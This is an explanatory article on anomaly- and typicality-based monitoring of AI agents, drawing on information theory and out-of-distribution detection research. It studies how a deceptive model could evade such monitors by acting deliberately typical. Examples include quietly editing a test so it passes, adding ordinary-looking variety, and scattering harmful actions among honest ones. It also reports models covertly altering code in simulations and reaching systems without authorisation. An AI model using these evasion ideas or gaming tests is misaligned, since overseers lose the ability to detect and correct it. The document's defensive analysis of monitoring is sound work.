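# Typicality-Based Monitoring and AI Models That Deliberately Behave Typically

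## What the monitor looks for and whom it has to catch

In typicality-based monitoring, software learns how a computer system normally behaves and flags departures from that behaviour. Security engineers have used it against intruders since the 1980s. It now also helps people oversee AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Unlike most monitored systems, a capable agent may be able to work out what the monitor will classify as normal and behave that way to avoid being flagged.

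Suppose a software company uses a coding agent that routinely lists the files in a project, opens a few, edits one, runs the tests and commits the change, which means saving it to the shared code. The monitor compares each new command with a record of several months of these commands and gives rarer ones higher scores. If the agent tried to send the company's password file to an unknown server, that command would get a high score and an engineer would get an alert. But if the agent edited a test so that it passed when it should fail, then ran the tests and committed the change, the scores would stay low, because the agent has edited tests thousands of times and every command resembles its past ones. The company would lose a safety check without any engineer being alerted.

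A monitor that recorded the content of each edit might have done better. But programmers routinely change tests for good reasons, and an agent trying to weaken a test can look for an edit that resembles those legitimate changes.

### Two ways to detect trouble

One way to detect trouble is to write down what harm looks like and search for it. Virus scanners do this when they look for the code of known viruses, as does a rule that blocks any command that would delete a customer database. Each alarm is easy to explain because it matches a specific description, but the method can only catch harms that somebody thought of beforehand.

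A typicality-based monitor needs no such description. It compares new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record or model of normal behaviour, and flags whatever is unusual. This gives it some chance of catching harm that nobody foresaw. But because it detects rarity rather than harm, it will raise an alarm when an engineer gives the agent its first task in a new programming language, and it will miss damage that takes a common form.

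The method goes back to a general model of intrusion detection that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. A system built on this model keeps a historical profile of each user, matches each new activity log entry with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary, and reports anomalies. Early profiles included typing speed, how often a user issued commands, and counts of particular commands. Later researchers also profiled characteristic sequences of commands.

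Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, applied the idea to programs. A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They recorded the system calls of programs with special privileges, and gave evidence that short sequences of calls distinguish normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs. They built the baseline by running a program through as many of its normal uses as they could and by tracing it in a live environment.

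This carries over to AI agents only in part. A program of that sort does a few things over and over, so its normal behaviour is narrow and a break-in has a good chance of standing out, whereas a coding agent's work changes with every assignment. The source of the baseline also differs. An intruder on a stolen account has to guess at the owner's habits, but a monitored model's baseline may consist largely of its own earlier behaviour, which it can reproduce by carrying on as before.

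### Counting the monitor's mistakes

Monitors of both kinds usually produce a score. For a typicality-based monitor the score measures how surprising a piece of behaviour is given the baseline (information theory has an exact notion of the unsurprising, the typical set, made up of outcomes whose surprise is close to the average). Someone then chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags everything that scores above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful behaviour that it lets through. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, as in these invented counts for a test on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless sessions of an agent's work:

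| Threshold | Harmful sessions flagged (of 100) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 10,000) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 50 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 80 | 200 | 20% | 2% |
| Low | 95 | 1,500 | 5% | 15% |

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report a single number that covers all thresholds, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They plot the share of harmful sessions flagged against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a monitor whose scores carry no information has an AUROC of 0.5. Connecting the three points in the table with straight lines, and extending the lines to the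 lower-left and upper-right corners of the plot, gives an AUROC of about 0.95.

That figure makes the monitor look better than it is, because most of the area comes from thresholds at which the monitor would flag far more harmless work than anyone could review. It is useful to also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful cases. In the table that rate is 15%, so to catch 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, the company would also get alerts on 1,500 harmless ones.

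All of these numbers depend on both the monitor and the test cases, and a deceptive model can change which harmful actions the monitor has to catch. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold and the harmless sessions, so it stays the same as long as honest work does. The miss rate depends on which harmful sessions were tested. If the 100 sessions came from agents with no reason to avoid the monitor, then 5% is the miss rate for agents that don't try to look normal. A model that took only harmful actions with low scores might have a miss rate close to 100% against the same monitor at the same threshold, and readers couldn't tell this from the table.

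### The model the monitor has to catch

A deceptive model is one that pursues aims its overseers would reject and acts to hide them. Here, a model has an aim if its behaviour steers towards some outcome in a range of situations. The monitor's task is the same whether or not the model has intentions in the human sense.

Much of what goes wrong with AI systems falls outside this definition. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things good monitoring can detect. A model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't trying to escape notice. Some such errors are common actions and others are rare ones, so the share the monitor catches depends on luck and on the baseline.

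When a model is misused, the bad aim belongs to a person, and the model itself need not be hiding anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases in which people tried to use the company's Claude models for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other malicious purposes. Such people may well disguise what they are doing, but the company has other evidence, such as the account and its history of requests.

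The hardest distinction to draw is between a deceptive model and one that misbehaves openly. An agent may break rules because it pushes too hard towards its assigned goal, yet leave the whole attempt visible in its logs. By Anthropic's preliminary account, its incidents in the summer of 2026, in which models reached real computer systems without authorisation, were roughly of this type. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Such conduct can be dangerous, but a monitor has a fair chance of detecting it because the model does nothing to hide it.

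Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which models acting as agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that current models can act covertly, but because researchers built the scenarios, they don't show how often models would do so in ordinary work. A covert act in one scenario is also less serious than a hidden aim that a model carries from task to task, which is what worries developers most.

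Anthropic is more confident that it has no undetected deceptive model than that its safeguards would prevent one from causing catastrophic harm. One central claim of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which would include such a model, is "very unlikely". The report separately rates catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", compared with "likely" for misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. The lower rating makes sense because safeguards of every kind work less well against a problem nobody has located, and the model may also be adjusting its behavior to the monitoring.

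A deceptive model may hide its aims clumsily, taking actions that no honest agent would take, and a typicality-based monitor could be very good at catching it. A model is harder to catch if it also behaves typically on purpose, choosing actions because the monitor will classify them as normal. This requires some ability to predict the monitor, which may vary between models.

### What developers run in 2026

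No major developer relies on typicality alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The model reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts), or both. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports that third-party organisations and governments use such monitors too. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally, and notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

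Much of this review happens after the agent has finished its work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the usual sequence, in which a monitor model reads the transcript and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge the flagged cases and decide what to do. This monitoring is explicitly meant to address the risk that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage work such as safety research.

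The instructions to these reviewers mostly concern harm and rule-breaking. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's reviewer for internal coding agents looked for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company had by October: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Anthropic has a real-time classifier for its high-risk tests. When a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

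Security monitoring is the clearest use of typicality. Anthropic reports that it has expanded its visibility into its host machines so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it occurs. The language-model reviewers probably also use typicality, without having been designed to. A reviewer deciding whether a step looks suspicious will draw on what an agent with that task would normally do, so it has less reason to examine a typical step closely. It is hard to say how much this matters, and the effect will vary with the reviewer's instructions.

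Language-model reviewers also weaken one of the old arguments for typicality. Security engineers wanted anomaly detection because a list of known attacks could not cover new ones. A language model given a general description of harm can detect cases that no list contains, provided it interprets the agent's actions correctly. Typicality is then most useful where that interpretation fails, for example when the harm takes a form that the model does not identify as harm.

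Outsiders have little evidence on how well the combination works. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts but not how many of the flags survive later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which shows little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI also warns that detection rates on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. That condition is hard to meet for a deceptive model, because it would choose its attack with the monitor in mind.

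Monitoring is one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places it alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and measures that block an action. If a typicality-based monitor failed completely against a deceptive model, the other safeguards would remain, but a developer who had counted on the monitor would have overestimated how much protection they all gave together.

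A model that selects its actions to look normal must still avoid any action that the monitor would score above the threshold. The monitor's protection is the difference between the most harm the model could do with no monitor and the most it could do while staying below the threshold. If the most harmful actions are all strange, the difference is large, and the monitor is useful even if it never raises an alarm. If the model could do serious harm through commands as ordinary as the edited test, the difference is small. A real model will also misjudge some of the scores, and each misjudgement gives its overseers a chance of catching it that this calculation leaves out.

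## What "typical" means and how it is tested

How much harm a model can do below the threshold depends on what the score measures. The coding agent's monitor gave rarer commands higher scores, so an agent that took only common actions would never trigger an alarm. A monitor can instead measure how far an agent's mix of common and rare actions departs from the usual mix, so that an agent that never does anything rare also stands out. Both kinds of score are based on surprise, a quantity in information theory.

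### Surprise, entropy and the typical set

The surprise of an outcome x, measured in bits, is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is its probability under the baseline. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The surprises of independent events add up because their probabilities multiply. The entropy H of a distribution is the average surprise of the outcomes it produces, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

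A sequence of n independent outcomes belongs to the typical set if its surprise per outcome is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H + ε

Averages vary less as sequences get longer, so for any margin ε, nearly every sequence the source produces will be typical once n is large enough. But the typical set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members, which can be a tiny fraction of all possible sequences.

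Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A head has a surprise of 0.152 bits and a tail 3.32 bits, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, or 46.9 bits for 100 tosses. The likeliest single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprise of only 15.2 bits. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion of them:

| Tails in 100 tosses | Surprise of each such sequence (bits) | Number of such sequences | Their total probability |
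|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | 46.9 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13.2% |
| 15 | 62.7 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3% |
| 20 | 78.6 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |

*The Source Coding Theorem*, a textbook chapter by MacKay (2003), uses the same probabilities. With its margin of 0.29 bits for 100 tosses, the typical set contains every sequence with 1 to 19 tails. Together these sequences have 99.8% of the probability, and the run of 100 heads falls just outside the set. MacKay warns that typical sequences are not equally likely. In this set, a sequence with one tail is more than 10¹⁷ times likelier than one with 19.

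Something similar happens with images and other continuous data, for which a model gives each point a density (probability per unit of volume). A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, has its highest density at the centre. But when d is large, almost no samples land near the centre, because so little of the volume is there. Each coordinate adds σ² on average to a sample's squared distance from the centre, so most samples lie at a distance of about σ√d. In 100 dimensions with σ = 1, more than 99% of them are between 8 and 12 units from the centre.

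The typical set of this Gaussian is a shell at the same distance. With natural logarithms, the surprise of a point at distance r is a constant plus r²/2σ², and the average surprise is the same constant plus d/2. Subtracting one from the other, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, arrive at this condition for a single point to be typical:

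½ |d − r²/σ²| ≤ ε

The left side is zero at r = σ√d. In 100 dimensions, it equals 50 at the centre but rarely exceeds 20 for actual samples.

### House numbers that looked too normal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the intuitive expectation that a good model of normal data will give strange data a low likelihood, meaning a low probability or density. They used Glow, an image model that can compute exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN set.

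The house numbers got higher likelihoods than the model's own training images. Their average surprise was 2.39 bits per dimension, against 3.39 for the training images and 3.46 for new images from the same dataset, CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the average house number was about 3,300 bits less surprising than the average new CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few unusual images could not explain the difference. Two other kinds of image model gave the same result, and so did Glow when the researchers trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

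A monitor that flagged only low likelihood would do much worse than guessing here. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for this pair of datasets, which means the house number got the higher likelihood in about 94% of image pairs.

The failure is less common outside images. Kim and colleagues ran a plain likelihood test on 47 tabular datasets, where each record is a list of features, usually fewer than 100. They counted a failure only if most of 13 other detection methods beat the likelihood test by a clear margin, which rarely happened. The likelihood test had the highest average AUROC of all the methods, 0.86. They attribute the difference from images to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

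Plain likelihood may work well on an agent's log when the log is reduced to a small table, such as hourly counts of commands, files opened and network connections. It may work less well on the full text of the commands and edits, which has many more dimensions and strong correlations, as images do. Kim and colleagues tested four collections of text in compressed numerical form. The likelihood test scored between 0.50 and 0.76 on them, and none of the other methods did much better.

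### The test step by step

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the house numbers were in the position of the 100 heads. When the researchers drew samples from the CIFAR-10 model, it never produced anything resembling a house number, however high the density it gave to them. So they proposed checking whether data lie in the model's typical set. Nobody can write down that set for a large neural network, but the definition needs only an average surprise and an entropy, and it is possible to estimate both. The test has four steps:

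1. Estimate the entropy as the average surprise of the training data under the model.
2. Take normal data that the model did not train on, and draw many random batches of m items from it, with repeats allowed. For each batch, record the absolute difference between its average surprise and the entropy estimate. (This kind of resampling is called a bootstrap.)
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these differences fall below it.
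4. For a new batch of m items, compute the same difference, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

In symbols, with Ĥ as the entropy estimate, the test flags a batch when

| −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ) − Ĥ | > threshold

The third step sets the false-alarm rate at about 1% without any examples of abnormal data, as long as normal behaviour doesn't change. The first step can also use samples drawn from the model, but that worked less well. With a Glow model of clothing images and batches of 25, the version based on training data flagged every batch of pictures of letters, while the version based on samples flagged none.

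Batch size made a large difference in most of the experiments. The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged:

| Model and its training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
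| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches make a steady difference easier to detect, because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items. For an agent, a batch might be the commands in one session. But the monitor has to wait for the batch to fill, and a harmful command may run before then.

In the last row, the letters and the clothing had almost the same distribution of likelihoods under that model, so there was no difference to find. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces did even worse on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their average surprise was closer to the entropy estimate than that of new faces, so no threshold could have flagged the photographs and passed the faces. More data also doesn't help when the other source's typical set lies entirely inside the baseline's.

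### Behaviour that is too regular

The test uses an absolute difference, so it flags surprise that is too low as well as too high. The house numbers fail the test because they are too predictable. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier density-threshold method that flagged abnormally high density.

This rules out the simplest way for a model to look normal, which is to always take the most common action. Suppose the coding agent takes that action nine times in ten during routine work. A model that took it at every one of 100 steps would fail over the session as a whole, like the coin that gave 100 heads, even though no single step would look odd. To pass, the model would have to do slightly unusual things at about the ordinary rate, such as reopening a file it had already read or running a search it didn't need.

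The same rule will flag harmless work that is very regular. A nightly job that runs the same five commands has almost no surprise, and a monitor whose baseline comes from varied programming work would flag it every night. The company could give such jobs their own baseline, but someone would then have to decide which sessions count as nightly jobs.

Unlike coin tosses, an agent's actions also depend on one another. After a failed test run there may be only two or three sensible next steps, whereas a new assignment could begin in many ways. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the theory to text from language models, where the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the text before it. The paper shows that when a model generates a long text, the average surprise of the tokens is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the model's predictions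 across the text. A monitor built on this result could use a lower expected level of surprise after a failed test run than at the start of an assignment.

### What a single average leaves out

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, ninety heads followed by ten tails have a total surprise of 46.9 bits, exactly what the entropy predicts. The sequence passes the test even though its order suggests that someone swapped the coin, because the average surprise depends on how many rare outcomes there are, not on their order. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) makes the broader point that very different data can pass a typical-set test if their likelihoods are similar.

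One response, used in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), is to compare batches on many likelihoods, each computed by a different internal node of the model. This should catch some differences that cancel out in the overall average. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no test of single observations can beat chance against every possible alternative, even with perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. Developers therefore have to decide which departures from normal matter for their test.

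Zhang and colleagues also question whether the typical set deserves its special role. For 100 flips of a coin biased toward heads, swapping one sequence in the typical set for the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. If the typical set is used because it is small and contains nearly all the probability, the new set is at least as good, and 100 heads would then count as normal.

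They think the house numbers scored well because the model overestimated their probability. Suppose a source produces a million outcomes with equal probability and never produces 10,000 other, foreign outcomes. If a model mistakenly moves 1% of the probability to the foreign outcomes, each of them gets one chance in a million. Each real outcome now gets slightly less, 0.99 in a million. The model still generates real outcomes 99% of the time, and its average surprise on them rises by only about 0.1%. With 100 foreign outcomes, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough. If they are right, the typicality test works because it happens to correct for a known error in image models.

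Whichever side is right, it makes sense to examine unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, because a baseline for an agent's behaviour will also come from an imperfect model. The dispute matters more when an alarm goes off, since very low surprise may mean either that the agent was strangely regular or that the baseline model is wrong about that kind of behaviour.

### Typical in which description?

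Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a density model with no estimation error would not settle what is anomalous, because density depends on how the data is described. Suppose an agent's tasks take between 1 and 100 minutes, with every duration equally likely, so the density is flat. If an engineer records the logarithm of the duration instead, the new scale spreads out the short tasks and compresses the long ones, and a one-minute task now has a hundredth of the density of a 100-minute task. A monitor that looks for low density would flag nothing in the original durations but would flag the shortest tasks in the logarithms, even though each record can be converted exactly into the other.

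In general, when a reversible function f changes the description, the density at x is divided by |f′(x)|, the amount by which f stretches the scale there. (In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant replaces f′.) Le Lan and Dinh use this rule to show that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of description can give the points any chosen positive densities, and can therefore rank them in any order from normal to anomalous.

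The typicality test has the same weakness. A reversible change of description can spread the data evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Every point then has density 1, so its surprise and the entropy are both zero, and every batch passes the test. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of description can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

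In one example of the problem, about one pixel in a thousand in an image is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the range of the white ones, so the two have equal density. Even when given the exact distribution, both the density method and the typicality test accept the white pixels and flag only a dark grey that a viewer could hardly tell from black.

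Zhang and colleagues reply that an outcome the source can never produce remains impossible however the data are described. That is true, but it helps only if abnormal data are impossible under the baseline. Le Lan and Dinh point out that practical models assign some probability to every outcome, and that even slight noise in the data removes the clear boundary between possible and impossible outcomes.

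One solution is to compare two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of possible anomalies. A change of description rescales both by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. But this requires an assumption about how anomalies are distributed, and the main reason for using typicality was to avoid making one.

An agent's commands are separate items, not points on a continuous scale, so the stretching argument does not apply to them directly. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories creates an analogous problem, because similar inputs may count as the same or as different. Suppose the software company's log records only the type of command. The edited test then counts as an edit, which might be one action in four and have a surprise of 2 bits. If the log also records the kind of file, the action counts as an edit to a test, perhaps one action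 in 32, or 5 bits. If it records whether the test now checks less than before, the same edit might be one in 1,024, or 10 bits. These figures are invented, but any real log involves such choices, and an action is typical only relative to the features the log records.

Recording the full text of each edit does not solve the problem. Nearly every edit is then unique, and its surprise may run to hundreds of bits, depending mostly on its length and wording. The few extra bits from a weakened check are hard to detect amid that variation. Image researchers have met the same difficulty. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), several studies argue that low-level features, which are similar across datasets, dominate an image's likelihood and outweigh what the image shows. Newer methods therefore often test a model's internal representation of the data.

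But internal representations also keep some features and drop others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. In larger image classifiers, keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting those features required examples of the foreign images, and the best features for one foreign set made detection of other sets worse. A developer who picks the features for an agent's log before seeing any sabotage has no such examples and has to guess which differences will matter.

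## Whether harmful behaviour is unusual

A typicality test can show that an agent's behaviour differs from the baseline, which protects against harm only if harmful behaviour differs too. This assumption could mean that most harmful behaviour is unusual, that harmful behaviour is unusual when nobody hides it, or that it must be unusual, so that even someone who knew exactly how the monitor worked could not do harm without standing out. The third and strongest claim must be true for the monitor to reliably catch a deceptive model that picks its actions to look normal. Experiments on collected examples can test how often harm stands out, including when nobody has disguised it, but they cannot establish that it must always do so.

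### Learning from safe text alone

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the premise. It treats language model safety as a problem of detecting out-of-distribution text, meaning text of a kind that the baseline rarely or never contains. Most safety filters learn from labelled examples of harm, but the paper's detector, T3, learns only from safe text.

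The paper's baseline is about 40,000 harmless prompts (the texts that users give to a model), taken from public collections of instructions for AI assistants. The main text lists three collections, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Three text encoders (neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers) then map each prompt to a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together.

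T3 judges a new prompt by its neighbours in each of these spaces. Around every baseline prompt it draws a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest neighbours in the baseline. Around every new prompt it draws a ball that reaches the k nearest of the other new prompts in the same batch. With m prompts in the baseline, this gives four measures:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one baseline ball, and 0 if it lies inside none.
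- Density is the number of baseline balls that contain the new prompt, divided by km.
- Recall is the share of baseline prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one baseline prompt lies inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 if none does.

T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, which gives twelve numbers for each prompt. To learn which combinations are normal, it splits the safe prompts into two halves and measures one half against the other. One variant fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a sum of several bell curves, to the results. The other fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. Both variants give a new prompt a high anomaly score if its twelve numbers fit the safe pattern poorly.

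Ganguly and colleagues prove that the measures respond to differences between safe and harmful prompts, given enough data. If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, the average precision of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the baseline grows, while that of safe prompts approaches 1. Coverage can reveal a difference even if the two kinds occupy the same regions in different proportions. Let λ be the ratio of baseline prompts to new prompts, and let r(y) be the density of safe prompts at a point y divided by the density of harmful ones. The average coverage of harmful prompts then approaches

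1 − E[exp(−λk·r(y))]

where the average is over harmful prompts. For safe prompts the limit is 1 − exp(−λk), which is always higher if the distributions differ.

Suppose λ = 1 and k = 5, so the average coverage of safe prompts is 99.3%. If r is 0.2 for half of the harmful prompts and 1.8 for the other half, their average coverage is 81.6%. The whole drop comes from the prompts with r = 0.2. Those with r = 1.8 have a coverage of 1 more than 99.9% of the time, so this measure would not help to find them. The proofs also assume that the distributions differ, and how much they differ has to be measured experimentally.

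### From offensive posts to ordinary requests

The paper reports its errors as false-alarm rates at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the SVM variant has a reported rate of 2.0%. DuoGuard, a filter trained on examples of harm, has 75%. But T3's own rates rise steeply on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Harmful texts | T3 with SVM | T3 with GMM |
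|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| AdvBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 17% | 16% |
| JailbreakBench | Prompts meant to overcome a model's refusals | 45% | 54% |
| BeaverTails | Requests for harmful content | 88% | 78% |
| XSTest | Requests worded much like harmless ones | 88% | 81% |

These figures are probably miss rates, although the paper defines them differently; lower is better under either definition. One of the paper's smaller tests used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another test, the rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The reported rate seems to be the share of harmful prompts that passed when the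 threshold was set to accept 95% of safe ones. If so, the SVM variant missed 2% of the OffensEval posts and 88% of the XSTest requests while flagging one safe prompt in twenty.

The most likely explanation for the rise is that detection weakens as harmful texts resemble ordinary requests more closely. An offensive tweet differs from an instruction to an assistant in vocabulary, format and purpose, whereas a harmful request in XSTest may differ from a harmless one by a word or two. But nobody measured the resemblance separately, and the benchmarks also differ in length and subject, so the trend is only weak evidence for this explanation.

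On the two benchmarks at the bottom of the table, DuoGuard, which learned from examples of harm, did better than both variants of T3. Its AUROC was 0.84 on XSTest, compared with 0.68 and 0.58 for T3, and 0.85 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.73 and 0.61. Most of the requests in these benchmarks are not disguised, but a harmful question in plain words can still look like thousands of harmless ones. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that harm always stands out when nobody hides it.

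### Harm or a change of source

The good results at the top of the table are also open to question, because the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. The safe texts were instructions for an assistant, and the harmful ones were social media posts. T3 might have rated a harmless post about the weather as just as unusual, but the test included no harmless social media posts.

The tests on specialised subjects have the same problem. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm leaves a consistent geometric trace. But the safe prompts in the comparison came from the general collection, so the detector could have done well by recognising the subject. Recognising the subject can be easy. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the baseline, nearly every method they tried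 could pick out harmless texts about philosophy, literature or cooking.

Ganguly and colleagues ran a fairer test by taking both kinds of text from one source, OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. They fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on the other 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. The AUROC was 0.91 for the GMM variant and 0.93 for the SVM variant, with reported error rates of 22% and 25%. A difference of source therefore can't fully explain how well T3 separates harmful text from safe text, and this is the paper's best evidence that harmful requests tend to be unusual. However, DuoGuard, a filter trained on harm, had about the same AUROC, and Llama Guard, another such filter, had a lower error rate of 15%.

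A second test of this kind used the hh-rlhf dataset, which contains pairs of responses from an AI assistant, one chosen by a human rater and one rejected. With the chosen responses as the baseline, neither T3 nor any other method could detect the rejected ones better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably blame the baseline, since many chosen responses contain profanity and the two responses in a pair are often nearly the same. A rater may also reject a response for being unhelpful, so the test measures small differences in quality more than it measures harm. But a monitor also has to detect small differences when an agent makes an ordinary edit for a bad purpose.

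The make-up of the batch is a less obvious problem. Recall and coverage compare a new prompt with the rest of its batch, and in a benchmark a harmful prompt shares its batch with many others from the same dataset. If these prompts resemble one another, each has close neighbours in the batch, so the ball around it is small and contains few baseline prompts.

Suppose one harmful prompt arrives in a batch of ordinary ones. Its ball has to grow until it reaches k ordinary prompts. It will then contain about as many baseline prompts as a ball around a harmless prompt would, because the baseline and the rest of the batch are samples of the same ordinary use. For a batch of n prompts, the expected recall is k/n wherever the harmful prompt lies, so recall and coverage don't distinguish even a very strange harmful prompt from a harmless one.

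That leaves precision and density, which had reported error rates between 21% and 35% when Ganguly and colleagues tested the two pairs of measures separately on four benchmarks. The reported rates for recall and coverage were below 4%. Much of T3's accuracy may depend on harmful texts arriving together, but a deceptive model could scatter a few harmful actions among thousands of honest ones.

### When harmless text is the stranger

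For unusualness to be a sign of harm, harmful behaviour should also be more unusual than new but harmless behaviour. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detectors that read the internal activity of six language models at the end of each response. The detectors were fitted to about 206,000 safe examples per model. Some of these came from the same benchmarks as the harmful examples, so a difference of source explains less of the result than it does for T3.

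On the five larger models, the two main detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, while a simple classifier trained on labelled harm scored between 0.97 and 0.99. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the safe examples, the simpler detector caught between 26% and 68% of the harmful ones, depending on the model. These results support the view that harmful behaviour is unusual more often than chance would suggest, but a monitor that catches only 26% of harmful examples is a weak safeguard.

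The researchers then added harmless text from two sources missing from the baseline: sentence-completion problems and ordinary requests for help. At the same threshold, the simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this text. With the new text included among the safe examples, its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

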